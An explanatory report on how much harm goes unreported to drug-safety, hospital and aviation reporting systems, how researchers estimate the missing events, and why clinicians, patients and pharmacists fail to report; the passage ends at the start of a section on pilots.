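# Underreporting in Adverse-Event Systems and What It Predicts for AI Incident Reporting

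## What is underreporting, and how can unreported events be counted?

Underreporting occurs when events are not reported to a system that exists to collect them. Medicine regulators, hospitals and aviation authorities have asked people to report harm for decades, and researchers who looked for the same events by other means have repeatedly found that a large share went unreported. The underreporting rate is the share of events that nobody reported to a given system. The rate is specific to each system because a nurse may tell her hospital about a bad reaction to a drug but never tell the national regulator.

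Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have recently written incident-reporting requirements for AI developers. There is no long record of AI incident reports from which to judge how many reports these requirements will produce, but medicine and aviation do have long records.

An adverse event is harm to a person during care or the use of a product, whatever its cause. The narrower term "adverse drug reaction" means a harmful, unintended response to a medicine taken at a normal dose. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

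### Three kinds of reporting system

National drug-reaction databases exist because clinical trials are usually too small to reveal rare reactions, so many come to light only after a medicine is on sale. *Improving reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2009), a systematic review, lists the main reporting systems as Britain's Yellow Card scheme, the US programme MedWatch, and the World Health Organization's international programme, based in Uppsala. All of them depend on spontaneous reporting, in which regulators wait for clinicians, patients and manufacturers to report cases and do not search for them. Before the US Food and Drug Administration began merging its systems in 2026, its staff handled about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, which also covered vaccines, devices, food and tobacco. Staff check the reports for signals, which are patterns that suggest a hazard and call for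 investigation.

Hospital incident systems work on a smaller scale. Staff fill in forms about events such as falls, wrong doses and infections, and the hospital uses the forms to find out what went wrong. US hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, must track errors and adverse events and analyse their causes. When the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) checked on patients discharged in October 2008, every hospital under review had an incident system, and administrators said they relied on it heavily to identify problems.

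The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a confidential program started in 1976, grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 in December 1974. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* recounts that a United Airlines crew had an incident that October that foreshadowed the crash, but the airline shared the lesson only inside the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds the system, and NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, runs it. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report incidents and near misses. NASA's analysts remove the names, and the FAA waives penalties for many inadvertent violations if the person reports within ten days. The reports are confidential but not anonymous, since NASA initially knows who sent them and may phone for details. NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023. By September 2025, according to its *Supporting Statement*, it expected about 126,000 a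 year, of which airlines would forward 107,100 from safety forms their employees had already filled in.

### The reporting chain

An event is reported only if someone notices it, recognises it as reportable, links it to its cause, and sends a report. Each step loses some of the events that reach it, so the share of all events that are reported is the product of the shares that pass each step.

The table starts with 1,000 events and uses shares that are invented but not far-fetched. The right-hand column assumes that everyone who reaches the last step reports.

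| Step | Share passing | Events left | Events left if everyone reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 0.8 | 800 | 800 |
| Recognised as reportable | 0.5 | 400 | 400 |
| Linked to its cause | 0.7 | 280 | 280 |
| Reported | 0.5 | 140 | 280 |

So 14% of events reach the system, although no single step loses more than half. If everyone were willing to report, that share would only double to 28%. Teaching staff to recognise every reportable event they notice, with no change in willingness, would have the same effect (0.8 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28). This matters for policy because promises of immunity act mainly on the last step, as do fear of blame, lack of time and the other deterrents a would-be reporter weighs.

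There is evidence that events are lost at the earlier steps. In 2025 the inspector general asked hospitals about patient harm that their own systems had missed. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that many events were missed because staff did not consider them harm or because recording them was not standard practice, which is a failure of recognition. Staff can also fail to notice events. *Improving reporting of adverse drug reactions* describes a US telephone survey of outpatients in which medical staff were unaware of nearly half the drug reactions that the patients suspected, although they had seen those patients within the previous 72 hours.

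Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic to correct disease statistics, and call it the surveillance pyramid. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which 90% of infections cause symptoms, 60% of people with symptoms seek care, and doctors or laboratories report 55% of those who do. The product of these shares is just under 30%, so each reported case represents about 3.4 infections. This correction factor is one divided by the share reported, so it would be about seven in the 14% case above.

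This method also multiplies errors. If each of the four shares in the table were wrong by ten percentage points in the same direction, the share reported could be as low as 7% or as high as 26%. Real estimates vary just as widely. One calculation collected by Gibbons and colleagues put the correction factor for salmonella infections in the Netherlands at 24.7, with a plausible range from 5.2 to 64.7. Their British figures range from 3.2 to 40, depending on who made the estimate and how. A correction factor for any reporting system is therefore suspect if it is given as a single number with no stated uncertainty.

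### Why a count of reports is not a rate of events

Calculating a rate requires the number of events and the number of chances for them to happen (doses taken, patients admitted, flights flown), and reports alone provide neither. The number of reports is the true number of events multiplied by the share reported, and either can change without the other. If the example's 1,000 events happen again the next year, and a newspaper story raises the last step from 0.5 to 0.75, reports will rise by half, from 140 to 210, with no increase in danger.

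Rates "cannot be established with reports", according to FDA slides on the drug database. FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* lists publicity and the time a product has been on the market among the factors that influence whether people report an event. The count can also be too high. The FDA does not require reporters to prove that the drug caused the harm, so some reports describe the patient's underlying illness or the effect of another medicine. Several people may also report the same event, so NASA's analysts merge those reports into one record.

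ASRS intake fell 39%, from 107,879 reports in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic sharply reduced air travel. The count alone does not show whether flying became safer, more dangerous or neither. The rise to 126,000 is not evidence of worsening safety either, since most reports now arrive through airlines, and the total would rise if one more airline began forwarding its forms. FAA guidance therefore warns against using the reports to determine distributions or trends, but recommends them for identifying hazards.

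### Estimating what is missing

To measure underreporting, investigators have to find events without relying on the people who report them. The most thorough method is chart review, in which trained reviewers read a sample of patient files and look for harm, reported or not. Reviewers for the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) did this for a random sample of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. They later checked with the hospitals whether an incident system or any other surveillance had picked up each event. About half of the events had not been picked up by either.

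Reading files is slow and costly, so many researchers first screen them for triggers, clues such as an abnormal laboratory value or a blood transfusion, and read closely only where a trigger appears. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*, a systematic review, calls record review the widely accepted gold standard, but reviewers can find only what staff wrote down, and they do not always agree. The *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites an average agreement of 0.65 between reviewers using the best-known trigger method, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Definitions also affect the count. Published estimates of the share of acute-care inpatients who suffer an adverse event run from 3% to 40%, according to *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health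 Records*, so the estimated share of events that go unreported depends heavily on which figure is used.

Drug-safety researchers do intensive searches by following a defined group of patients and asking about reactions throughout. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) did this for two kinds of eye drops in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*. They compared reactions per 10,000 daily doses in an active study with spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold. Dividing by doses makes the two figures comparable, though not every dose sold is taken.

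Where two incomplete lists of the same kind of event exist, their overlap can reveal how much both have missed. The method comes from ecology, where *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* traces it to catching, tagging and recapturing animals. Suppose that a hospital's incident system holds 200 events and its file of patient complaints holds 150, and that 30 events appear in both. Of the 150 complaints, 30 also reached the incident system, which is one in five. If complaints are a fair sample of all events, then the incident system holds one in five of everything, and 200 is a fifth of 1,000. As a formula:

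total = (events on list A × events on list B) ÷ events on both = 200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000

The two lists together hold 320 different events, so about 680 are on neither. Multiplying the 170 events found only on the first list by the 120 found only on the second, then dividing by the 30 found on both, gives the same estimate.

The estimate assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an event's presence on one does not change its chance of being on the other. Suppose that staff who file an incident form also encourage the family to complain. The overlap grows, say to 60, and the formula gives 500 events when there are still 1,000. This positive dependence makes the estimate too low. Negative dependence makes it too high. If staff skip the form because they think a complaint has dealt with the matter, the overlap might shrink to 15 and the estimate would double to 2,000. Severity can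 produce positive dependence even when neither list influences the other, because a death tends to appear on both and a mild rash on neither. A clerk who fails to see that two entries describe the same event also shrinks the overlap and inflates the estimate.

In practice, positive dependence seems to be the more common problem. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* gives an example from workplace deaths in Norway, where once the police and the labour inspectorate know of a death, the examining physician has probably heard too and writes it on the death certificate. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* describes the same problem with two official registers, which the researchers merged and compared with church records. A third list helps because researchers can then test how the other two depend on each other,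 but *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* found only one study in its field that used three.

In Sweden, one register of work injuries held 70,063 cases, an insurer's list held 44,075, and 31,189 appeared on both. The method's simple formula gives an estimate of about 16,000 injuries on neither list. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* adjusted for sex, age and country of birth, to make it more plausible that the two lists were independent, and estimated 13,522. Both estimates are reasonable, and the difference between them is a fair measure of how much the modelling changes the result.

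Researchers can also survey a random sample of the people involved, so that the answers do not come only from those inclined to report. The US telephone survey of 198 outpatients found 83 drug reactions, compared with one spontaneous report. Such surveys are limited because people forget events and some decline to answer. In a British study of stomach infections, described by Gibbons and colleagues, researchers dealt with forgetting by contacting participants every week and asking anyone who had been ill for a stool sample.

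NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service surveyed pilots on a large scale about safety incidents to estimate the rates that ASRS cannot provide, but it produced little useful information. A committee of the National Academies found no evidence that the team had planned how to analyse the answers or used early data to fix the questionnaire. It advised against using the public data to estimate rates or trends. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reported this advice to pilots in the trade press. The committee did credit the project with some methodological strengths, so the failure reflects problems with this survey more than with surveys in general.

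Automatic recording removes the need for a human reporter. A flight data recorder logs altitude whether or not the crew notices anything, and does so more accurately than they can. According to FAA guidance, even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the recorded distance. The hospital equivalents are patient monitors and software that flags abnormal laboratory results. Real-time monitoring flagged 40% of 94 harm events that hospitals had captured in the inspector general's sample, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

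But a machine records only what someone has set it to record. In one US hospital, reviewers read 1,142 charts and compared them with the diagnostic codes in the computer. About two-thirds of the codes for drug reactions were correct, but the codes picked up only 10% of the reactions that arose during a hospital stay. A pilot's written account can also explain why the crew descended too early, which a flight recorder doesn't capture.

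Each field estimates unreported events with the method its records allow. Drug-safety researchers mostly compare spontaneous reports with intensive monitoring of patients in hospitals and general practice. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* reports that, by this measure, about nine in ten reactions go unreported. For hospitals, the usual standard is chart review, because almost every patient has a file. Aviation relies on automatic recording, which works much better for deviations from an assigned altitude than for misheard instructions or crew fatigue. For events like those last two, the FAA says only that the reports NASA receives are a portion of those people could have sent.

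## How much goes unreported in drug safety, hospitals and aviation?

Researchers have estimated underreporting many times for medicines and several times for American hospitals. In most of these studies, the reporting system had recorded less than a fifth of the harm that a deliberate search found. Aviation has no estimate of comparable quality.

### Drug reactions

The main figure for medicines is a median underreporting rate of 94%, from Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006). They looked for every study that gave a numerical estimate, whatever its method or setting, and found 37 from 12 countries. In each study, researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions. The underreporting rate is the percentage of those reactions that never reached the local, regional or national spontaneous reporting system.

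The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the studies, ran from 82% to 98%, so the share of reactions reported ran from 18% down to 2%, a ninefold difference. A regulator with 100 reports about a drug would infer about 560 reactions from the first figure and 5,000 from the second. The median gives small and large studies equal weight, so 94% describes the typical study, and the share of all drug reactions worldwide that go unreported could be different.

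Some evidence from general practice suggests that doctors report dangerous reactions more often than mild ones. In five of the ten general-practice studies, the median underreporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious or severe ones, so doctors reported serious reactions about four times as often (20% against 5%). But in five of the eight hospital studies, the median underreporting rate for serious reactions was 95%. Overall, Hazell and Shakir found no significant difference in underreporting between general practice and hospitals.

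Underreporting was somewhat lower, at 85%, in 19 studies that each followed a specific serious reaction to a specific drug. This figure may slightly understate the problem, because researchers tend to choose drugs and reactions that someone already suspects are linked, and doctors who have heard of the suspicion are more likely to recognise a case.

No later review of the same breadth appears to have replaced Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* gives a similar estimate, that about nine in ten reactions go unreported, but it may rely on some of the same studies. The age of Hazell and Shakir's figure matters because reporting has changed. They called for research on whether internet forms and reports from pharmacists, nurses and patients would help, so many of the 37 studies probably describe systems that had none of these.

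### Intensive searches in a few hospitals

Hospitals' own incident systems also miss drug harm, even though the reports stay inside the hospital. In *The Incident Reporting System Does Not Detect Adverse Drug Events*, Cullen and colleagues (1995) studied every patient admitted to three intensive care units and two general medical wards at one teaching hospital between February and July 1993. They found 54 adverse drug events, a term that covers harm from medication errors as well as reactions to normal doses. Staff had filed an incident report or called the pharmacy hotline about three of them, or 6%. Staff had reported two of the 26 serious or life-threatening events.

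Staff had also reported one event that the researchers missed, so the overlap method from the previous section can be used. With 54 events on one list, four on the other and three on both, it gives 54 × 4 ÷ 3 = 72 events, about 17 of them on neither list. Three matches are too few for a firm total (two would have given 108), but the extra report is evidence that the intensive search was also incomplete. The 6% is uncertain too. Allowing only for chance, three reports for 54 events are compatible with a true share anywhere between about 2% and 15%.

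Cullen's team then asked hospital administrators, nursing leaders and staff nurses to vote on whether each event should have led to a report, and whether it would have. All three groups agreed that most of the events justified a report, but that staff would seldom have filed one. Unlike the staff on the ward, the voters had been told that a drug had harmed the patient.

Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater...*, widened the search to every kind of harm. They took a random sample of 795 adults who had stayed more than a day in one of three large US hospitals in October 2004, and compared three ways of finding adverse events:

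- The Global Trigger Tool, a form of chart review in which four reviewers looked for triggers and two physicians then judged whether harm had occurred.
- The Patient Safety Indicators, a set of automated checks that pick out possible harm from the diagnostic codes assigned at discharge.
- Each hospital's own voluntary reporting system.

The three methods together found 393 events, or 49 for every 100 admissions. The trigger tool found 354 of them, the indicators found 35 and the voluntary systems found four (1%).

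At one of the hospitals, a separate physician-led team read the same patients' complete records, giving Classen and colleagues a stricter standard for judging the methods. The trigger tool had identified 94.9% of the patients who suffered at least one adverse event, the indicators 5.8%, and the voluntary system none. A larger set of diagnostic codes, developed in Utah and Missouri, identified 46.6% of the harmed patients but also wrongly flagged about one in ten unharmed patients.

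The 1% may understate how much staff reported. The counts for the three methods add up to exactly 393, so the tally credits each event to only one method. Either no two methods found the same event, or the researchers assigned shared events to one of them. If they credited the trigger tool with events that staff had also reported, staff reported more than four. Five of the ten authors also held posts at the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the tool. The choice of hospitals probably did not exaggerate the problem, though, because Classen's team picked hospitals with well-funded, externally recognised safety programmes, where staff would be expected to report more than elsewhere.

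Kennerly, Kudyakov and colleagues (2014) got a similar result when they applied the same trigger tool across a large Texas health system. They found that voluntary reports and the Patient Safety Indicators together would have revealed less than 5% of the adverse events that arose in hospital.

### A national sample of Medicare patients

One teaching hospital, or three leading ones, cannot represent the whole country, so the US health department's inspector general drew a random sample. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) covers 780 of the 999,645 Medicare patients who left acute care hospitals in October 2008. Nurses screened the records with a modified Global Trigger Tool, and coders looked for diagnoses that had arisen after admission. Physicians then reviewed the 420 cases flagged by either method or by a readmission within 30 days, and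 identified 302 harm events. Of these, 128 met the office's criteria for serious harm, such as a prolonged stay, permanent injury or death. The other 174 required treatment but caused no lasting damage.

The inspector general then described each event to the hospital concerned, asked whether an incident system had captured it and, if so, requested the paperwork. Replies from 189 hospitals covered 293 events, of which the hospitals had captured 40, or 14%.

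Severity made no significant difference to whether staff reported an event. They had reported only two of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability, and the systems had no record of four deaths from bleeding caused by blood thinners. The type of event mattered much more. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample, but only one of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. Falls are sudden and obvious, whereas infections develop over days. Some administrators told the inspector general they worried that this imbalance draws safety work towards falls and away from slower harms such as blood clots.

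The 14% may be slightly too low. The inspector general acknowledged that hospitals might not have disclosed every event they had captured, because two years had passed, their record-keeping varied and some feared liability. The figure could instead be too high if the physicians missed harm that nobody wrote down. No one has measured either error.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), a companion to the main study, gives the inspector general's second measurement, using the October 2018 sample from the previous section. (CMS is the agency that runs Medicare.) It counts 299 harm events among the 770 patients, at 179 hospitals. The office received answers about 266 of the events. Hospitals had captured 94 of these and failed to capture 49%, compared with 86% in the earlier study.

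Hospitals are confirmed to have captured 94 of the 266 events (35%) and missed 49%. According to Fierce Healthcare, the inspector general could not establish whether they had captured the other 16%, so they may have missed as many as 65%. These percentages exclude the 33 events for which no hospital replied. The survey went out in 2023, five years after the patients had left hospital, which may explain why so many answers were inconclusive.

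### Did hospitals really improve?

The confirmed share rose from 14% to 35%. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise, because simple sampling error is only about four percentage points either way for the first figure and six for the second. A change in what the inspector general counted is a better explanation for at least part of it.

In the 2012 study, the inspector general asked whether events had reached an "incident reporting system" and interpreted the term fairly generously, accepting documents such as infection-tracking logs and the minutes of safety committees. The question in the 2025 study was broader and covered incident reporting "or other surveillance systems". Record review had brought 54% of the 94 captured events in that study to light, and real-time patient monitoring was the second most common method. For the first study, the office interviewed 34 administrators, and 18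 said that they already combined staff reports with reviews of medical records. An event found only in such a review might not have counted as captured in 2012 but would have in 2025.

Some of the improvement may still be real. Both studies include hospital-acquired conditions, a list of complications that Medicare won't pay hospitals extra to treat. In the earlier sample, incident systems captured one of the eight such conditions. In the later one, hospitals said they failed to capture four of 13, so they may have captured as many as nine. This comparison holds the type of event roughly constant, but it doesn't correct for the broader meaning of "captured", and the numbers are very small.

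The inspector general's 2025 memo describes the drop in missed events from 86% to 49% as a sign of improvement. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, an overview of the office's work, says only that hospitals "may have improved" and calls the new results similar to those of a decade earlier. It also warns against directly comparing the share of patients harmed in the two periods (27% and 25%), because the method and the Medicare population both changed. The warning seems to apply to the capture rates too, because the office calculated them using events identified in the same physician reviews.

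Hospitals probably now know about more of the harm they cause, though how much more is uncertain, and much of the gain probably came from people and machines looking for it. The figures contain little evidence that staff became more willing to report. In the second study, hospitals were still no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm. Teaching hospitals missed more than others did, which the inspector general thought might reflect their more complex care.

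The inspector general also found large reporting gaps outside hospitals. Nursing homes failed to report 43% of the falls that caused major injury and put a Medicare resident in hospital, according to a study the office published in September 2025. In a 2023 study, it found that home health agencies failed to report over half of such falls. Staff are bound to notice when a resident leaves for hospital with a serious injury, so most of these reports must have gone missing late in the reporting chain. The hospital infections that nobody recorded probably dropped out earlier.

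### Aviation has no comparable figure

NASA's confidential system, ASRS, receives more than 100,000 reports a year, and there is no reliable estimate of what share of incidents they represent. According to the FAA, people may not know that the system exists, motivation to report differs considerably between parts of the aviation community, and incidents that seem minor are less likely to be reported. People who have broken a rule may also report to reduce their culpability, although the FAA considers this increasingly the exception. The reports therefore probably overrepresent rule violations relative to hazards in which nobody was at fault.

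ASRS also does not check whether most reported events happened as described; the exceptions are reports that lead to an alert message. In the hospital studies, physicians confirmed each event before anyone asked whether staff had reported it. The share of incidents reported to ASRS can't be calculated because there is neither a verified number of reported incidents nor an independent total to divide it by.

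The National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service, NASA's survey of pilots, was meant to supply the total number of incidents. If its count for some kind of incident was higher than the official one, the difference would seem to measure underreporting.

The dispute is over whether the survey's answers can support that interpretation. The National Academies committee advised against using the public data to calculate rates, so anyone who treats a gap between the survey and the official counts as proof of hidden incidents is relying on figures the committee considered unfit for that purpose.

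Even a well-run survey can suggest underreporting where there is none. Suppose that 100 near-collisions happen in a year, each between two aircraft, and that crews report every one, so the official list has 100 incidents. A survey of pilots, correctly scaled up to all flights, would count 200 because both crews remember the same event. Comparing the two figures would wrongly suggest that half of all near-collisions go unreported. Memory can add to the error, since a pilot asked about the past two months may include a frightening incident from three months ago. To compare the two sources, investigators would have to use the same unit, period and definition of a near-collision for both.

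Matching individual records would avoid these problems. The hospital researchers did this by taking known events and looking for a report of each one. For altitude deviations, flight recorders could supply the known events. But NASA strips identifying details from each report before it enters the database, and it may not give the FAA anything that would reveal who was involved. An outside researcher with a recording of a deviation therefore cannot find out whether the crew reported it. This confidentiality encourages people to report, but it makes underreporting very hard to measure.

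### Which differences come from the method?

The table shows the share of events that reached each reporting system. For the drug review, this is 100% minus the median underreporting rate.

| Field | Method and sample | Events found | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug reactions (Hazell and Shakir) | Intensive searches compared with spontaneous reports, 37 studies | Varies by study | 6% (middle half of studies: 2–18%) |
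| Specific serious drug reactions (Hazell and Shakir) | As above, 19 studies | Varies by study | 15% |
| Drug harm in hospital (Cullen and colleagues) | Intensive search in five units of one hospital, 1993 | 54 | 6% |
| All harm in hospital (Classen and colleagues) | Trigger tool and two other methods, 795 patients in three hospitals, 2004 | 393 | 1% |
| All harm, Medicare patients (HHS OIG, 2012) | Screening and physician review, 780 patients, 2008 | 302, with replies on 293 | 14% |
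| All harm, Medicare patients (HHS OIG, 2025) | Medical record review, 770 patients, 2018 | 299, with replies on 266 | 35% captured, 49% missed, 16% unclear |
| Aviation incidents (ASRS) | No usable independent count | Unknown | Unknown |

Much of the gap between 1% and 35% comes from what each team counted as reported. Classen's study allows a direct test because the patients and hospitals are the same under both counts. Staff voluntarily reported four of 393 events, or 1%. Adding the 35 events found by automated indicators raises the share to 10%, without any more reports from staff. The 2025 figure for Medicare patients includes automated monitoring and record review, so it is more comparable to the 10% than to the 1%.

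The drug and hospital figures also measure reporting to different places. A drug reaction in Hazell and Shakir's review generally had to reach a regional or national system, whereas an event in the inspector general's studies only had to reach the hospital's own records. The table therefore does not show that doctors report drug reactions less conscientiously than nurses report falls. The same event can count as captured under the hospital standard but unreported under the drug standard. According to the companion memo, hospitals passed on to Medicare or the states only a few of the events they had already captured.

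How broadly a study defines harm seems to explain little of the difference in reporting rates, even though counting every minor injury enlarges the total number of events. In the inspector general's first study, staff reported temporary and serious harm at similar rates, so leaving out temporary harm, which made up more than half of the events, would barely have changed the 14%. Small samples matter more. Cullen's 6% is so uncertain that it is compatible with the inspector general's 14%.

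Comparisons within a single study are more trustworthy than comparisons across studies, because the same people applied the same method throughout. The best-supported differences are between types of event. In the inspector general's first sample, the incident system captured every fall but almost no catheter infections or similar complications. The evidence on severity is weaker. General practitioners seem to report serious drug reactions more often than mild ones, but the hospital studies show little sign that worse outcomes are more likely to be reported.

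## Why do people who could report an event not report it?

Hospital staff reported every fall in the inspector general's first sample but almost no catheter infections. They more likely failed to recognise the infections as events to report than stayed silent for fear of blame, because a manager is at least as likely to blame a nurse for a fall as for an infection. People fail to report for different reasons at different steps of the reporting chain, so the right remedy depends on the step where reporting fails.

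### The "seven deadly sins"

Most research on why people do not report events is about medicines. In 1976 W. H. W. Inman, a British doctor and pioneer of drug-safety monitoring, published a list of attitudes that he thought kept doctors from reporting. Researchers call it the "seven deadly sins" but disagree about what was on it. *Factors affecting patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Al Dweik, Stacey and colleagues) lists complacency, fear of a lawsuit, guilt at having harmed a patient, ambition to publish the cases oneself, not knowing how to report, insecurity about reporting a suspicion, and indifference. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) lists nine attitudes under the name "seven deadly sins", leaves out guilt, and treats insecurity as a later addition.

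Several teams have tested the list against surveys of health workers. Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and Figueiras reviewed 45 studies in *Determinants of under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2009). García-Abeijon and colleagues, including Herdeiro and Figueiras, updated the review with 65 studies published between 2007 and 2021, and sorted the reasons under Inman's headings and a few new ones. The table gives the main reasons from the update. The third column shows the step where each reason seems to act, which is a judgement and not part of the review.

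| Reason | What it covers | Step affected | Studies (of 65) | Average share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Does not recognise the reaction, thinks only serious ones count, or does not know how to report | Recognised, and partly the later steps | 56 (86%) | 38% |
| Lethargy | Lacks time, postpones the report or forgets it | Reported | 55 (85%) | 33% |
| Complacency | Thinks only well-tolerated drugs reach the market | Linked to its cause | 30 (46%) | 29% |
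| Diffidence | Fears looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion | Reported | 29 (45%) | 27% |
| Insecurity | Thinks it nearly impossible to be sure the drug was responsible | Linked to its cause | 22 (34%) | 34% |
| No form | Has no reporting form to hand | Reported | 22 (34%) | 37% |
| Legal worries | Fears involvement in a lawsuit | Reported | 19 (29%) | 20% |
| Indifference | Thinks one case adds nothing to medical knowledge | Reported | 18 (28%) | 24% |
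| Payment | Thinks reporting should earn a reward | Reported | 14 (22%) | 22% |
| No duty | Thinks reporting is not their responsibility | Reported | 12 (18%) | 21% |
| No feedback | Heard nothing after earlier reports | Reported | 6 (9%) | 29% |

The last two columns rank the reasons quite differently. Lack of feedback appeared in only six studies, but in those studies an average of 29% of respondents mentioned it, not far behind the 38% for ignorance. Respondents could only give reasons that the questionnaire allowed for, and very few questionnaires used Inman's categories, so the number of studies partly reflects what researchers thought to ask. The share of respondents is the better guide to why people don't report, though for the rarer reasons it comes from a handful of surveys.

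Ignorance also covers several problems. Some doctors do not recognise a rash as a drug reaction, so the reporting process fails at an early step, and reassuring them would not help. Others recognise the reaction but do not know where to send the report, and a link on a screen could help them complete that last step.

García-Abeijon and colleagues updated the 2009 review and concluded that little had changed. Complacency appeared in almost the same share of studies. By their count, the share of studies that found legal worries fell from 64% (29 of 45) to 29% (19 of 65), while the share that found a wish for payment rose from 11% to 21%. The fall in legal worries doesn't show that doctors have become less afraid of lawyers, because the 2009 review drew mostly on European studies and two-thirds of the studies in the update come from Asia and Africa. Age, sex, profession and experience made little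 difference to reporting in either review.

The surveys are fairly weak evidence about causes. Only three of the 65 studies compared people who had reported a reaction with people who had not. In most of the others, researchers surveyed health workers once and treated their opinions as explanations. Response rates ranged from 16% to 100%, and none of the studies described the people who did not reply. People who ignore a questionnaire about reporting probably ignore reporting forms too, so the data may leave out those whose failure to report most needs explaining. The ranking barely changed when García-Abeijon's team looked only at the better half of the studies, but those studies have the same problem.

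Inman's vocabulary makes not reporting sound like a moral failing, which is unfair for some of the attitudes he describes. *Sins and Risks in Underreporting Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions* (2024), a philosophical paper, treats diffidence, insecurity and indifference as resting on value judgements. How sure a doctor should be before reporting depends on whether a false alarm or a missed reaction is worse. Doctors learn in ordinary practice not to claim a cause they cannot support, but drug regulators want reports on suspicion alone. A careful doctor who applies the usual clinical standard will therefore report too little, and needs to be told that the standard for reporting is lower.

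### Patients and pharmacists

Patients are well placed to notice a reaction, but most have never heard of the systems that collect reports. Al Dweik and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of patient reporting, 15 of which covered obstacles. In 14 of the 15, patients did not know about the reporting system. In the seven surveys that measured this, an average of 75% of respondents were unaware, with a range from 44% to 94%. In eight studies, patients were unsure who should report or to whom. Fear rarely came up, and only one study, in Uganda, found patients who worried that their doctors would disapprove.

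Some patients decide that a reaction is not worth reporting. In two British surveys, 62% and 86% of respondents thought only serious reactions were worth reporting, such as those that put someone in hospital or disrupted daily life. In five studies, patients expected the problem to go away once they stopped the medicine and saw no benefit in telling anyone. Those who did report mostly wanted to spare other people the same experience.

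Practical obstacles can also outweigh other reasons for not reporting. *Adverse drug reaction reporting by community pharmacists* reports a 2016 survey of 210 pharmacists in the Greater Accra region of Ghana. Asked why reactions go unreported in general, about two-thirds cited a lack of forms, and half said that pharmacists did not know the procedure or how to get a form. A quarter mentioned legal consequences, and about as many mentioned bad publicity for their pharmacy. Only two said that reporting was not part of their job. Because the question was about pharmacists in general, respondents could mention fear without admitting to it themselves, so the answers may reflect fear more accurately than answers to a direct question would have.

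### What hospitals told the inspector general

Surveys that ask people why they didn't report events can't capture events those people never noticed, so they overrepresent reasons that arise later in the reporting process. The inspector general's 2025 study avoids this problem because the office asked hospitals why they had missed events that its reviewers had already found.

Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, explaining them as known complications or side effects, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Another 16% did not meet the hospital's own criteria, and some hospitals required a record only when the patient died or suffered serious injury. (Fierce Healthcare gives 18% for this group, but TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* also gives 16%.) So more than 60% of the missed events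 went unreported because staff did not see harm or the hospital's rules did not count it.

Staff said that a further 20% were hard to tell apart from the patient's underlying disease, which is a failure to link the event to its cause. In 4% of cases the harm happened after the patient had left. Staff conceded that their systems should have caught 8%. The remaining cases, about 6%, have no published reason.

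Hospitals did not cite blame or lawsuits in these answers. Even if fear explained every event that staff said they should have caught and every event with no reason given, it would account for about 14% of the events hospitals missed. The true share could be higher, because the hospitals were answering a federal inspector five years after the events, and "we considered it a known complication" is much easier to say than "the surgeon would have been furious". Someone who is afraid of blame also has a motive to see a complication as unavoidable. The answers are good evidence that failure to recognize events is a large problem, but they don't rule out that fear is one too.

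The management consultant Mark Graban argues in Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) that staff stay silent because reporting changes nothing. Some evidence supports him. Of 48 captured events on which the inspector general had enough information, hospitals investigated 17, and only 11 of those led to any improvement. But futility is not among the published reasons, and it isn't needed to explain why staff don't report events they don't consider harmful. His explanation probably fits people who gave up on reporting better than it fits the 46%.

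The 46% also reflects a real disagreement about what should be reported. The inspector general counts harm from medical care whether or not it could have been avoided, and judged only 43% of the harm in this patient sample preventable. Many hospital staff seem to think that reporting exists to catch mistakes. Surgery and other procedures accounted for 73% of the missed events, and surgeons warn patients about many of the complications beforehand, so staff can easily regard them as expected. A ward that reported every expected complication would fill out many forms and learn little from them. But a hospital with twice the usual rate of a known complication will not find out unless someone counts the cases.

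The answers from the earlier study were similar. Administrators told the inspector general that staff did not consider 61% of all harm events reportable, and that another 25% were events staff usually reported but had not reported this time. The inspector general's office recommended at the time that federal agencies create a list of reportable events for hospitals. In 2025 it was still asking them to agree on definitions of harm, and its tracker lists that recommendation as open.

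### Pilots usually know

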